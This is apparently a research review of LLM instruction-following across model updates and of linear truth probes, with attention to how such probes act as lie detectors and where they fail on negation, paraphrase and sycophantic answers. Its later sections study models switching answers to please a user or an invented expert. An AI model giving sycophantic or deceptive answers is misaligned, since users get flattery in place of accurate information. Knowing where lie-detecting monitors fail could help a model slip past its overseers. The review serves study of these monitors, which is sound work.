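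A rate of 5.9% is low for any one requirement, but applications have many requirements. If the drops were independent, an application that relied on ten unstated requirements would have about a 46% chance of at least one large drop at each update. Stating all ten would lower that chance to roughly 26%.

However, more detailed instructions aren't always safer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines prompts that ask a model to judge search results. When newer model versions replaced older ones, a prompt based on a detailed rubric produced many more new errors than a simpler prompt in nearly all model families. A long prompt may have been tuned to the behavior of the model it was written for.

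### The limits of stating everything

Stating every requirement avoids relying on fragile unstated ones, but models meet stated requirements less often when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Compliance with some requirements fell much more than average. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples in code explanations, for instance, dropped by 81.3 points. The paper found no obvious conflict between requirements, so it attributes drops like this one to models' limited ability to follow many instructions. But the list for code explanations also includes a 500-word limit, so the model may not have had room for analogies and examples.

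On average, stating a requirement is still better than omitting it. In the two additional tasks, compliance was 78.5% when prompts stated 19 requirements and 59.5% for requirements left unstated. Leaving a requirement out makes sense mainly when the model would meet it anyway.

Average compliance also overstates how often a model meets every requirement in a long prompt. If a model meets each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time and the failures are independent, 78% of replies will meet all of them. If it meets each one 85% of the time, only about 5% will.

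Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 mostly newer models on combinations of constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Failing one constraint barely changed a model's chance of failing another. The share of replies that met every constraint fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. The test excluded incompatible constraints, so contradictions can't explain the decline.

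Real prompts contain contradictions. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined instructions at random without removing incompatible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions when given one at a time and 60% when given 20 at once, while GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. A request for output in JSON, a strict data format, was incompatible with nine other instructions, most of which asked for things JSON doesn't allow.

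How many instructions a model can follow depends on what they ask for. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, lists of rules, each for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. It could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

### Choosing which requirements to state

Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that decides which requirements to put in the prompt. It represents a prompt as a list r of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each requirement that the prompt states, and looks for the list with the highest score:

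r* = the r that maximises f(r)

Here f(r) is the average compliance with all the requirements, including those left out. Leaving out a requirement therefore does not lower f(r) if the model meets that requirement anyway, and may help the model meet the others.

With 19 requirements there are 524,288 possible prompts, and the optimiser could try only nine. It used Bayesian optimisation, which compares the choices in the better trials so far with those in the worse ones, then picks a combination to try next that is more like the better ones.

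On Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting prompts raised compliance by 3.8 points and were 41% to 45% shorter. Compliance rose by 8.7 points for product descriptions, 1.9 for code explanations and 0.7 for travel advice. The optimiser dropped 77% of the format requirements, compared with 53% of all requirements, as one would expect if models follow format conventions by default.

A different optimiser rewrites the prompt instead of selecting from a list. It gained 5.8 points when guided by a separate score for each requirement. The paper's headline figure of 4.8% is the average for the two methods. With only a general quality score to guide it, the rewriting optimiser gained about 2 points. On code explanations, however, this version almost caught up when the team let it spend as much money as the version with separate scores, so much of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

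The optimiser that selects requirements creates a risk that its compliance score doesn't measure. Each requirement it leaves out of the prompt becomes unstated, and compliance with unstated requirements is the most likely to fall sharply at the next model update. The shorter prompt is safe only if the developer keeps testing all the requirements and reruns the optimiser when the model changes, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

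Stronger models may also gain less from such methods. The team chose Llama 3.3 70B for these tests because it is weaker at following instructions. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise long lists of instructions, merging those that overlapped and stating which took priority when they conflicted. Compliance rose by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't improve for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

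### Unstated requirements in newer models

The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models, many of them newer, on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user never mentions. In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's earphones, one each. The model must connect the earphones and also make sure the phone plays the same sound in both ears at equal volume. It can find out that the phone's settings are wrong by checking them.

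The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so this score isn't an estimate of how often new models fail ordinary requests.

Comparing versions is more informative. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. Task selection may have affected these figures too, since the published list of models used to filter the tasks includes GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.1. Even so, the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is large and fits the earlier finding that an update can make a model worse at meeting requirements the prompt doesn't state.

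Missing details also affect AI agents that search for sources and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 176 cases in which researchers had added information to a question after seeing an agent's answer. The original questions most often lacked limits on scope, such as a time or place (45%), or precise technical terms (37%). The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, for instance by changing "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers", and gave both versions to three agents, including one built on GPT-5.4.

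Removing scope or technical terms from the prompt significantly lowered most scores, while removing preferences about the answer usually mattered less. The scores measure how well a report answers the original, complete question, so a good answer to the vaguer question can still lose points. The reports' citations remained as accurate as before, so checking the sources would not reveal that a report had answered a different question. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

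When questions were incomplete, more of the agents' search terms came from neither the user's question nor the documents they had found. The agents probably filled the gaps with what the model had learned in training.

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) found in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* that incomplete prompts cut performance on maths, medical and coding tasks by up to 95.3%. Ordinary prompt optimisers, which have no access to the missing details, recovered little of the loss. Guidelines on what users should include for a particular kind of task recovered much more. The coding guidelines cover details such as the exact function names and whether the order of the output matters.

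In that experiment, a language model that could see the correct answer simulated the users. The team rejected prompts that copied too much of the answer, but a paraphrased hint could get through, so real users may gain less from the guidelines.

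## Telling true from false after typos, reordering and translation

A model can answer a vague prompt badly even when its hidden states contain the information it needs. The problem would be deeper if the model recognised a fact in its usual phrasing but not after a few typos. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training probes to separate true statements from false ones, before and after changing the statements' surface form. The probes did worse as the statements became less familiar, and the team concludes that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. The decline appeared in most of the models, but part of it probably comes from where the probes read the hidden states.

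### Retraining the probes on altered statements

A probe trained on one wording can fail badly on another. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" (in effect a linear probe) trained on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In five models, its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. As with the shop's refund probe, the failure doesn't show whether the problem is in the representation or the probe.

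Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each altered version of a dataset and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. They attribute the remaining errors to the model's representation.

They read truth from the models in three ways. The linear probe is the logistic kind described earlier. The non-linear probe is a small neural network that can draw a curved boundary. Both use the hidden state of the statement's last token, at whichever of several layers worked best on the original statements. The remaining method, P(True), asks the model itself. After six worked examples, the prompt asks whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the score is

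P(True) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

P(True) has no training step, so nothing can adapt it to the altered text.

The ten models came from the Llama, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Of the four datasets, True-False contains simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA contain questions that often need some reasoning, and the team made statements from them by joining each question to one of its candidate answers.

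The team altered the statements by adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation marks at intervals of 25 down to 5 characters, reordering the words into "Yoda speak" ("Much to learn, you still have"), machine-translating the statements into French and Spanish, or negating them. Negating a statement reverses whether it is true, so its correct label changed too.

### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

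To put such different changes on one scale, the team used perplexity, on the reasoning that a model gives low probabilities to text unlike its training data. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a typo splits the third token into two, with probabilities of 1/256 and 1/2, the perplexity rises to 8.

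OLMo's training data is public, unlike that of most models, so the team could check whether perplexity tracks familiarity by counting how often the six-token sequences in each statement occur in the data. Across 12 versions of the True-False dataset, the correlation between average perplexity and the logarithm of the average count was −0.69. Perplexity therefore tracks familiarity only loosely, with about half of the variation unexplained. Scores also fell as statements became less familiar when the team measured familiarity with these counts instead of perplexity.

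### How fast the scores fell

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B, and their AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The non-linear probe's AUROC also fell on the other datasets.

The team compared rates of decline by plotting AUROC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of a dataset, and fitting a straight line. A more negative slope means a faster decline. The table shows the slopes for six of the models.

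| Model | True-False, linear probe | True-False, non-linear probe | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, non-linear probe | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
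| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Llama 3.1 8B's knowledge was no more robust on the MMLU questions it had answered correctly. On those questions alone, the non-linear probe's AUROC was higher throughout, but its slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all the questions. For P(True), the slope was −0.67 on the correctly answered questions and −0.59 on all of them.

### Does the largest model have the most fragile knowledge?

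The 70B model had the steepest slope for the non-linear probe, and Haller and colleagues suggest that greater size may make representations less robust. However, the slopes are a poor basis for comparing models. The team calls them standardised, but several fall outside the range of −1 to 1, which is impossible for a standardised slope with one predictor. Their sizes would make sense if they were percentage points of AUROC lost per unit of perplexity.

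If the slope is measured in percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity, it depends on the model's perplexities as well as on how much its AUROC falls. For example, when AUROC falls from 96% to 80% in two models, but perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in one and from 10 to 20 in the other, the slopes are −0.4 and −1.6. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so they could easily have steeper slopes even if their AUROC falls no further.

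In the 70B model, P(True) declined only about a quarter as fast as the non-linear probe. Perplexity can't explain this difference, because both methods used the same statements. When asked directly, the model could evidently still tell many altered true statements from false ones, so its hidden states must have contained information that the retrained probe missed.

The choice of layers is a likely reason. The team tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from the end and the last. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, these span the second half of the network. In the 70B model, which has 80, they fall between 20% and 35% of the depth and in the last tenth, leaving more than half of the network untested, including the middle.

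The slope of the linear probe's AUROC for Gemma 3 4B was 0.00 on all four datasets, with an error of 0.00. This makes the model look the most robust, but a zero slope is a good sign only if AUROC starts high, because a probe that had never learned to tell true from false would also produce one.

### Two slopes for MMLU

The slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 are both for the non-linear probe on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B. Haller and colleagues don't comment on the difference, but the choice of topics probably explains much of it. The −1.76 comes from the comparison of datasets, which used only 11 of MMLU's 57 topics. The −0.53 appears alongside the topic analysis, which used all 57, so it probably covers them all too.

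The 11 topics include high-school world, European and US history, which have three of the four steepest slopes among the 57. The slopes of individual topics average −1.06 for the 11 and −0.79 for all 57, so the selection explains the direction of the difference but not clearly its size. The rest might arise because a line fitted to pooled topics can have a different slope from the average of the topics' own lines. More training statements for the probe are an unlikely cause, because P(True) needs no training and shows a similar gap, −1.95 against −0.59.

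### Which topics held up

Haller and colleagues contrast world history with sociology and marketing, which they describe as well learned because the probes for these two subjects start with a high AUROC and decline slowly. Marketing has the highest initial AUROC, 0.91, but its AUROC declines at exactly the average rate (a slope of −0.79).

Familiar topics were not consistently more robust. US history has low perplexity but declined fast, while electrical engineering has high perplexity but barely declined. The team takes this as a sign that training on more text may do little for robustness, but the pattern could also come from measuring decline per unit of perplexity. If a given amount of noise doubled perplexity in every topic, a topic that started at 6 would rise by 6 and one that started at 15 would rise by 15, so the same loss would look much steeper in the first.

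Multiplying each slope by the topic's starting perplexity gives the estimated loss when perplexity doubles. If the slopes are in percentage points, the loss is 11.4 points for US history, 12.2 for marketing and 17.3 for world history. US history then looks no more fragile than marketing, but world history still looks more fragile.

Length may also matter. The history questions are roughly ten times as long as those in most other topics, so the last token's vector must summarise far more text. A low starting score also limits how far a topic's score can fall. Virology has the flattest slope, −0.05, but its probe started at 0.59, not much better than guessing.

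### Negation and translation

On the True-False dataset, typos, punctuation changes and reordering affected the probes' AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUROC. Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations are robust to negation, and that earlier truth probes failed on negated statements because of the probes themselves.

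However, retraining the probe makes this test too easy. Suppose a model ignored negation, so that "Paris is not in France" had the same hidden state as "Paris is in France". A new probe trained only on negated statements would learn the opposite labels and do as well as the original probe. P(True) can't reverse its labels this way, and its AUROC did fall on negated statements.

The models probably don't ignore negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes on the middle layers of multilingual models identified negative sentences with perfect accuracy. But judging whether a negated statement is true also requires combining the negation with the claim it negates. Training and testing one probe on a mixture of plain and negated statements would show whether the hidden states contain that combined result.

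Translation had the opposite effect, clearly lowering AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Perplexity may be misleading here because it is an average per token. Tokenizers often split words into more pieces in languages other than English, and the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict, which lowers the average.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of translation, found much less damage to the representation. It tested eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages, with separate probes fitted for each language. The probes' average AUROC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. The AUROC of the models' own verdicts fell further, from 0.870 to 0.823. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts in Arabic were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.523, while a probe on its hidden states reached 0.871.

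Ahmad and colleagues then shifted and rotated the hidden states for each language to line them up with the English ones, without changing the model's weights. The score for the Arabic verdicts rose to 0.841. Shifting and rotating vectors can't add information about a claim, so the hidden states must already have contained most of the information needed for the verdicts. Fitting the rotation to wrongly paired claims made the verdicts much worse than leaving the hidden states unchanged, so the improvement did not come from simply altering the hidden states. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, also found that probes for faithful answers worked well in Hindi and in mixed Hindi and English, but the models gave so few faithful answers in those two settings that the scores are less certain.

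The two studies of translation read the hidden state at different points. Ahmad and colleagues read it just before the model gives its verdict, in response to a prompt for one. Haller and colleagues read it at the end of the bare statement, where the model may not have computed whether the statement is true because the task doesn't require it. Haller and colleagues also used the layer that worked best in English for the translations, though a different layer might suit French or Spanish better. The two studies also used different statements and translations, so the reading position may not fully explain their different results.

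### Missing information or a bad place to look

Retraining a probe can't help if the change to the text has removed the information. A single typo can turn "The Titanic sank in 1912" into "The Titanic sank in 1812", which is false but would still be labeled "true".

*How High Is 0.6?* offers a way to correct for this, by comparing a probe's score with the best score that the input allows:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

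One study trained small models on a statistical task with a calculable floor (the score that simple features of the input can achieve) and ceiling (the score possible with the whole input). When the data changed, the probe's R² (the share of the variation it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the representation was as good as before, and R² fell because the data had become less informative.

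Haller and colleagues do not report a ceiling on accuracy for the altered statements, which they could estimate by asking people to judge them. The ceiling would probably be high for light typos, since *Brittlebench* found that similar damage almost never removed information needed to answer a question. Poor results after stray punctuation or reordering are better evidence against the models, because these changes keep every word and a patient reader could usually undo them.

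Models can also undo much of this damage themselves. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) split words into single characters and found that 51% to 97% of the original word tokens could be recovered from the hidden states, depending on the model and dataset. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* found neurons that respond to typos. Every model it examined had them in the middle layers, and Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers.

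This repair takes several layers. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts and then replaced some of the hidden states with those from the clean prompt. In the early layers, replacing the states of the damaged words had the largest effect on the answer. In later layers, the largest effect came from replacing the states of undamaged words, and finally that of the last token. The depth of these shifts varied by task. For a probe that reads one token at one fixed layer, a layer that works well on clean statements may therefore be too early for damaged ones, especially in the 70B model.

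The probes may also be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. When a model gave a false answer because of a misleading association, its hidden states looked much like those for a correct answer. If truth probes partly detect recall, typos could lower their scores by making familiar facts harder to recall, even if the model would judge the statement correctly when asked. Harder recall would still be a weakness in the model, but a narrower one than losing the knowledge.

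### Artificial noise and ordinary rewording

Most of the altered versions contain typos or punctuation noise, so these largely determine the slopes. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to put a stray mark every few characters, but they used such noise to push statements away from the training data. They included no ordinary paraphrases because paraphrases that keep the meaning and look unfamiliar are hard to generate. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a user asks the same thing in different words.

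*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a milder change by adding phrases such as "To be precise" before answers. A probe trained on the original answers scored an AUROC of 0.926 on altered answers to new questions, about 7% lower than before. This is an easy test because the answers themselves stayed intact.

Another way to study rewording is to keep the statement and change the question about it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how the model would answer a question about a sentence from that sentence's hidden state alone. For questions about truth, they asked the model to choose between "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". For questions about which language a sentence was in, they wrote the question in English, Italian, Spanish or Chinese.

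F1 measures how well the probe's answers match the model's. It combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of real labels the probe finds, and is 1 for a perfect match. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, F1 for truth was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.93 with the three pairs of labels. It varied slightly more when the question was translated, from 0.90 for Italian to 0.98 for English. Gemma 2 2B was less stable. Its F1 on the language question ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, and changing the truth labels made a noticeable difference in its early layers but little in the middle layer.

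These results don't contradict the decline that Haller and colleagues found. The probe read the same hidden state whichever question the model received, so only the answers the probe had to predict could change. The experiment shows that a probe can predict the answers to different questions about a sentence from one vector, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't test how typos in the sentence affect that vector.

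## Truth probes on kinds of statement they were not trained on

Retraining a truth probe for each new kind of text requires labelled examples, which are rarely available when the probe is used as an everyday lie detector. A probe trained on statements about cities, for example, must then be used without retraining on statements about chemistry, or on an answer a model gave to please a user. This can work only if the model represents truth in much the same way in all these cases.

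Researchers call a linear probe's weight vector a truth direction if the hidden states of true statements tend to lie further along it than those of false ones. Since 2023 they have disagreed about whether a model has one such direction or many.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported that Meta's Llama 2 models represent the truth of very different statements along a shared direction. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, so the truth direction wasn't just a measure of plausibility.

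In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on an older 30-billion-parameter Llama model, using statements about several topics. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic they were not trained on, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the plain versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth in simple datasets, such as being true and containing no negation, or being commonly believed.

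Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probe relies on a signal whose relationship to truth reverses in the new statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this signal may be close association. For example, "Paris" goes with "France" in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. In 2024, *Truth is Universal* explained the failure with two directions, one that tracks truth in every sentence and one that flips when the sentence contains a negation.

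How much each direction matters depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, these probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), but by the middle layers they ranked them well. Results also depend on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on plain statements beat chance on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, but for all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Beating chance is a weak test, but the two models clearly differ on it. The age of the model probably explains Levinstein and Herrmann's result. The weakness of early layers can't, because they probed their model's last few layers.

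Truth probes can also fail on new datasets, not only on negated statements. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA that was 82% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concluded that truth directions depend on the task and do not transfer between tasks.

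There is still reason to expect some signal shared across kinds of statement. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear together, as do false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, because this helped it predict what came next. A signal learned this way would reflect how reliable a text is, which may differ from whether a model is being honest with its user.

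### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right. On their view, a model has some truth directions that work for all kinds of statement, some that work for only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind of statement learns a mixture of these directions. If the probe fails on another kind, the model may still have a general direction that the training didn't isolate.

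They tested this on five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

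Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements of each kind except the ethical one. The team presented them as a model's replies to the request "Please tell me a fact".

The sycophantic set uses the model's own answers. The team asked Llama 3.3 70B science and maths questions from MMLU, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who favours a particular answer. If the model first answers A, switching to D when the expert prefers D counts as a lie, and repeating A when the expert prefers A counts as honest. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

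For the expectation-inverted set, the team prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expects falsehoods, the team counts true statements as lies.

Probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and they transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But AUROC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. A single probe trained on all the sets roughly matched the best specialised probe on each one.

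The comparison somewhat favours the five kinds of truth, because the team chose the layer and probe type by how well probes transferred among those five. Probes at another layer might have done better on the sycophantic set.

The two failures also mean different things. The labels in the expectation-inverted set reverse literal truth, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 there. A score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction to pretend disrupted the signal the probe relied on. The probe trained on everything can't be detecting literal truth, since it has to give the same sentence opposite labels depending on the prompt. It may instead detect whether a statement is what the context calls for.

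Some of the "lies" in the sycophantic set may not be lies, because a model that reads an expert's opinion could come to represent it as correct. A truth probe would then be right not to flag the answer. Llama switched its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so more often when it had been less confident, which is consistent with this explanation. The team repeated the analysis with only the answers that the model had given with a probability above 0.5, and separately with only those it had originally got right. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that a change of mind is the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

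### When ordinary cosine misleads

The obvious way to check whether two probes have found the same direction is to compute the cosine similarity of their weights. Ying and colleagues argue that this gives too much importance to directions in which hidden states hardly vary. They use a version that takes the variation into account:

cos_Σ(a, b) = (aᵀΣb) / [√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb)]

Here a and b are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The team calls the result Mahalanobis cosine similarity, after a related measure of how unusual a data point is.

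In an invented example with two entries, suppose that the first has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and they vary independently. The formula then multiplies the product of the first weights by 100 and leaves the product of the second weights unchanged:

| Probe a | Probe b | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.80 | (100 − 9) / 109 = 0.83 |
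| (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | (−1 + 25) / 26 = 0.92 | (−100 + 25) / 125 = −0.60 |

The probes in the top row look almost opposite, but they differ only in how they weight the entry that barely changes. For two typical hidden states, (10, 1) and (−10, 1), one probe gives scores of 13 and −7 and the other gives 7 and −13, so both rank the states in the same order. The probes in the bottom row look nearly identical but would usually classify the same state in opposite ways.

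Real hidden states are far more lopsided than this. Llama 3.3 70B uses 8,192 numbers per token, but the team estimates that its hidden states effectively varied along fewer than 200 directions. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of probes, whether or not they transferred. Across all pairs, it predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.98 for the Mahalanobis version. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the R² was always at least 0.95 for the Mahalanobis version and ranged from 0.01 to 0.55 for the ordinary cosine.

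The figure of 0.98 is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the test data. The probe trained on that kind of statement ranks the test statements almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with its scores must do well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind of statement, and anyone who has those can calculate the old probe's AUROC directly. Researchers can therefore use the measure to explain why a probe transferred, but not to predict whether it will.

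Two truth directions can be nearly at right angles by the ordinary cosine and still classify statements similarly, so a near-zero cosine alone is not evidence for separate kinds of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also reports failures of transfer, which the choice of cosine cannot explain.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to make the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophantic set in both the 70B and 8B base Llama models, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. However, post-training changes a model's behaviour and hidden states at the same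 time, so the comparison can't show that one change caused the other.

The effect also depends on the probe. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when the team trained the probe with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the idea that low transfer means separate mechanisms. It compares sycophancy and lying using identical prompt templates, and looks at attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention update. In the 20 most important heads, the cosine between the sycophancy and lying directions ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, so they overlapped substantially but were not identical. Ying and colleagues' prompts vary widely in format, from a bare request for a fact to a multiple-choice question with a biography, and this could account for some of the poor transfer. These differences don't easily explain why transfer was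 better in the base models, unless post-training also made hidden states more sensitive to format.

### Detecting truth and changing answers

A direction can predict truth without influencing what the model writes. To test this, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the internal computation of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by an average of 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, making the correct answer about 5% more likely or 7% less likely relative to the wrong one.

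The team suggests that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not controlling it. However, the test used only factual questions, which suits directions learned from facts. The general direction was also trained partly on the sycophantic set, and the direction specific to that set did even more harm. Repeating the test with a general direction trained without sycophantic answers would show whether those answers caused the harm.

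Marks and Tegmark had found a much larger effect on a different task. They asked Llama 2 13B to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and shifted its hidden states along a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones, the shift scored 0.85. General directions can therefore affect how a model labels statements, even if they don't help it recall facts.

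The score also depends on how the probe finds its direction. The 0.85 came from a direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one. A logistic probe trained on the same data scored 0.33, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A high score on this test doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 but was a poor truth detector.

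### A general direction or a sum of narrow ones

The success of the probe trained on everything is the main evidence that a general direction covers sycophantic answers too. But a probe can succeed on many kinds of statement when they share nothing. Suppose that hidden states have three entries and that each of three kinds of statement uses a different one:

| Kind of statement | True | False | Score from probe (1, 1, 0) | Score from probe (1, 1, 1) |
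|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Sums | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Flattery | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

A probe trained on one kind of statement fails on the other two, while a probe trained on all three classifies every statement correctly, even though its direction is only the sum of three narrow ones. This resembles the sycophancy result, in which probes transferred poorly but joint training fully restored performance. Ying and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that general directions may be such combinations.

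They also tried to isolate general and narrow directions. They trained a probe on all the kinds of statement, removed its direction from the hidden states, and trained another. The first five directions found this way worked on every kind. After removing these shared directions, they could still find ones that worked on a single kind of statement and were near chance on most others. Neither result is conclusive. If each kind of statement had several narrow directions, the procedure would find several sums of them, which could be mistaken for general directions. The remaining narrow directions might reflect quirks in how Gemini wrote its false statements, a risk the paper mentions.

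The decisive test for a shared truth direction is to leave one kind of statement out of the training data and try the probe on it. In the table, the probe trained on cities and sums fails on flattery because the three kinds have nothing in common. If they shared a direction, the probe would also work on flattery. The five kinds of truth meet a version of this test, because probes trained on any one of them work on the others. Ying and colleagues don't describe a similar test of a probe trained on everything except the sycophantic set.

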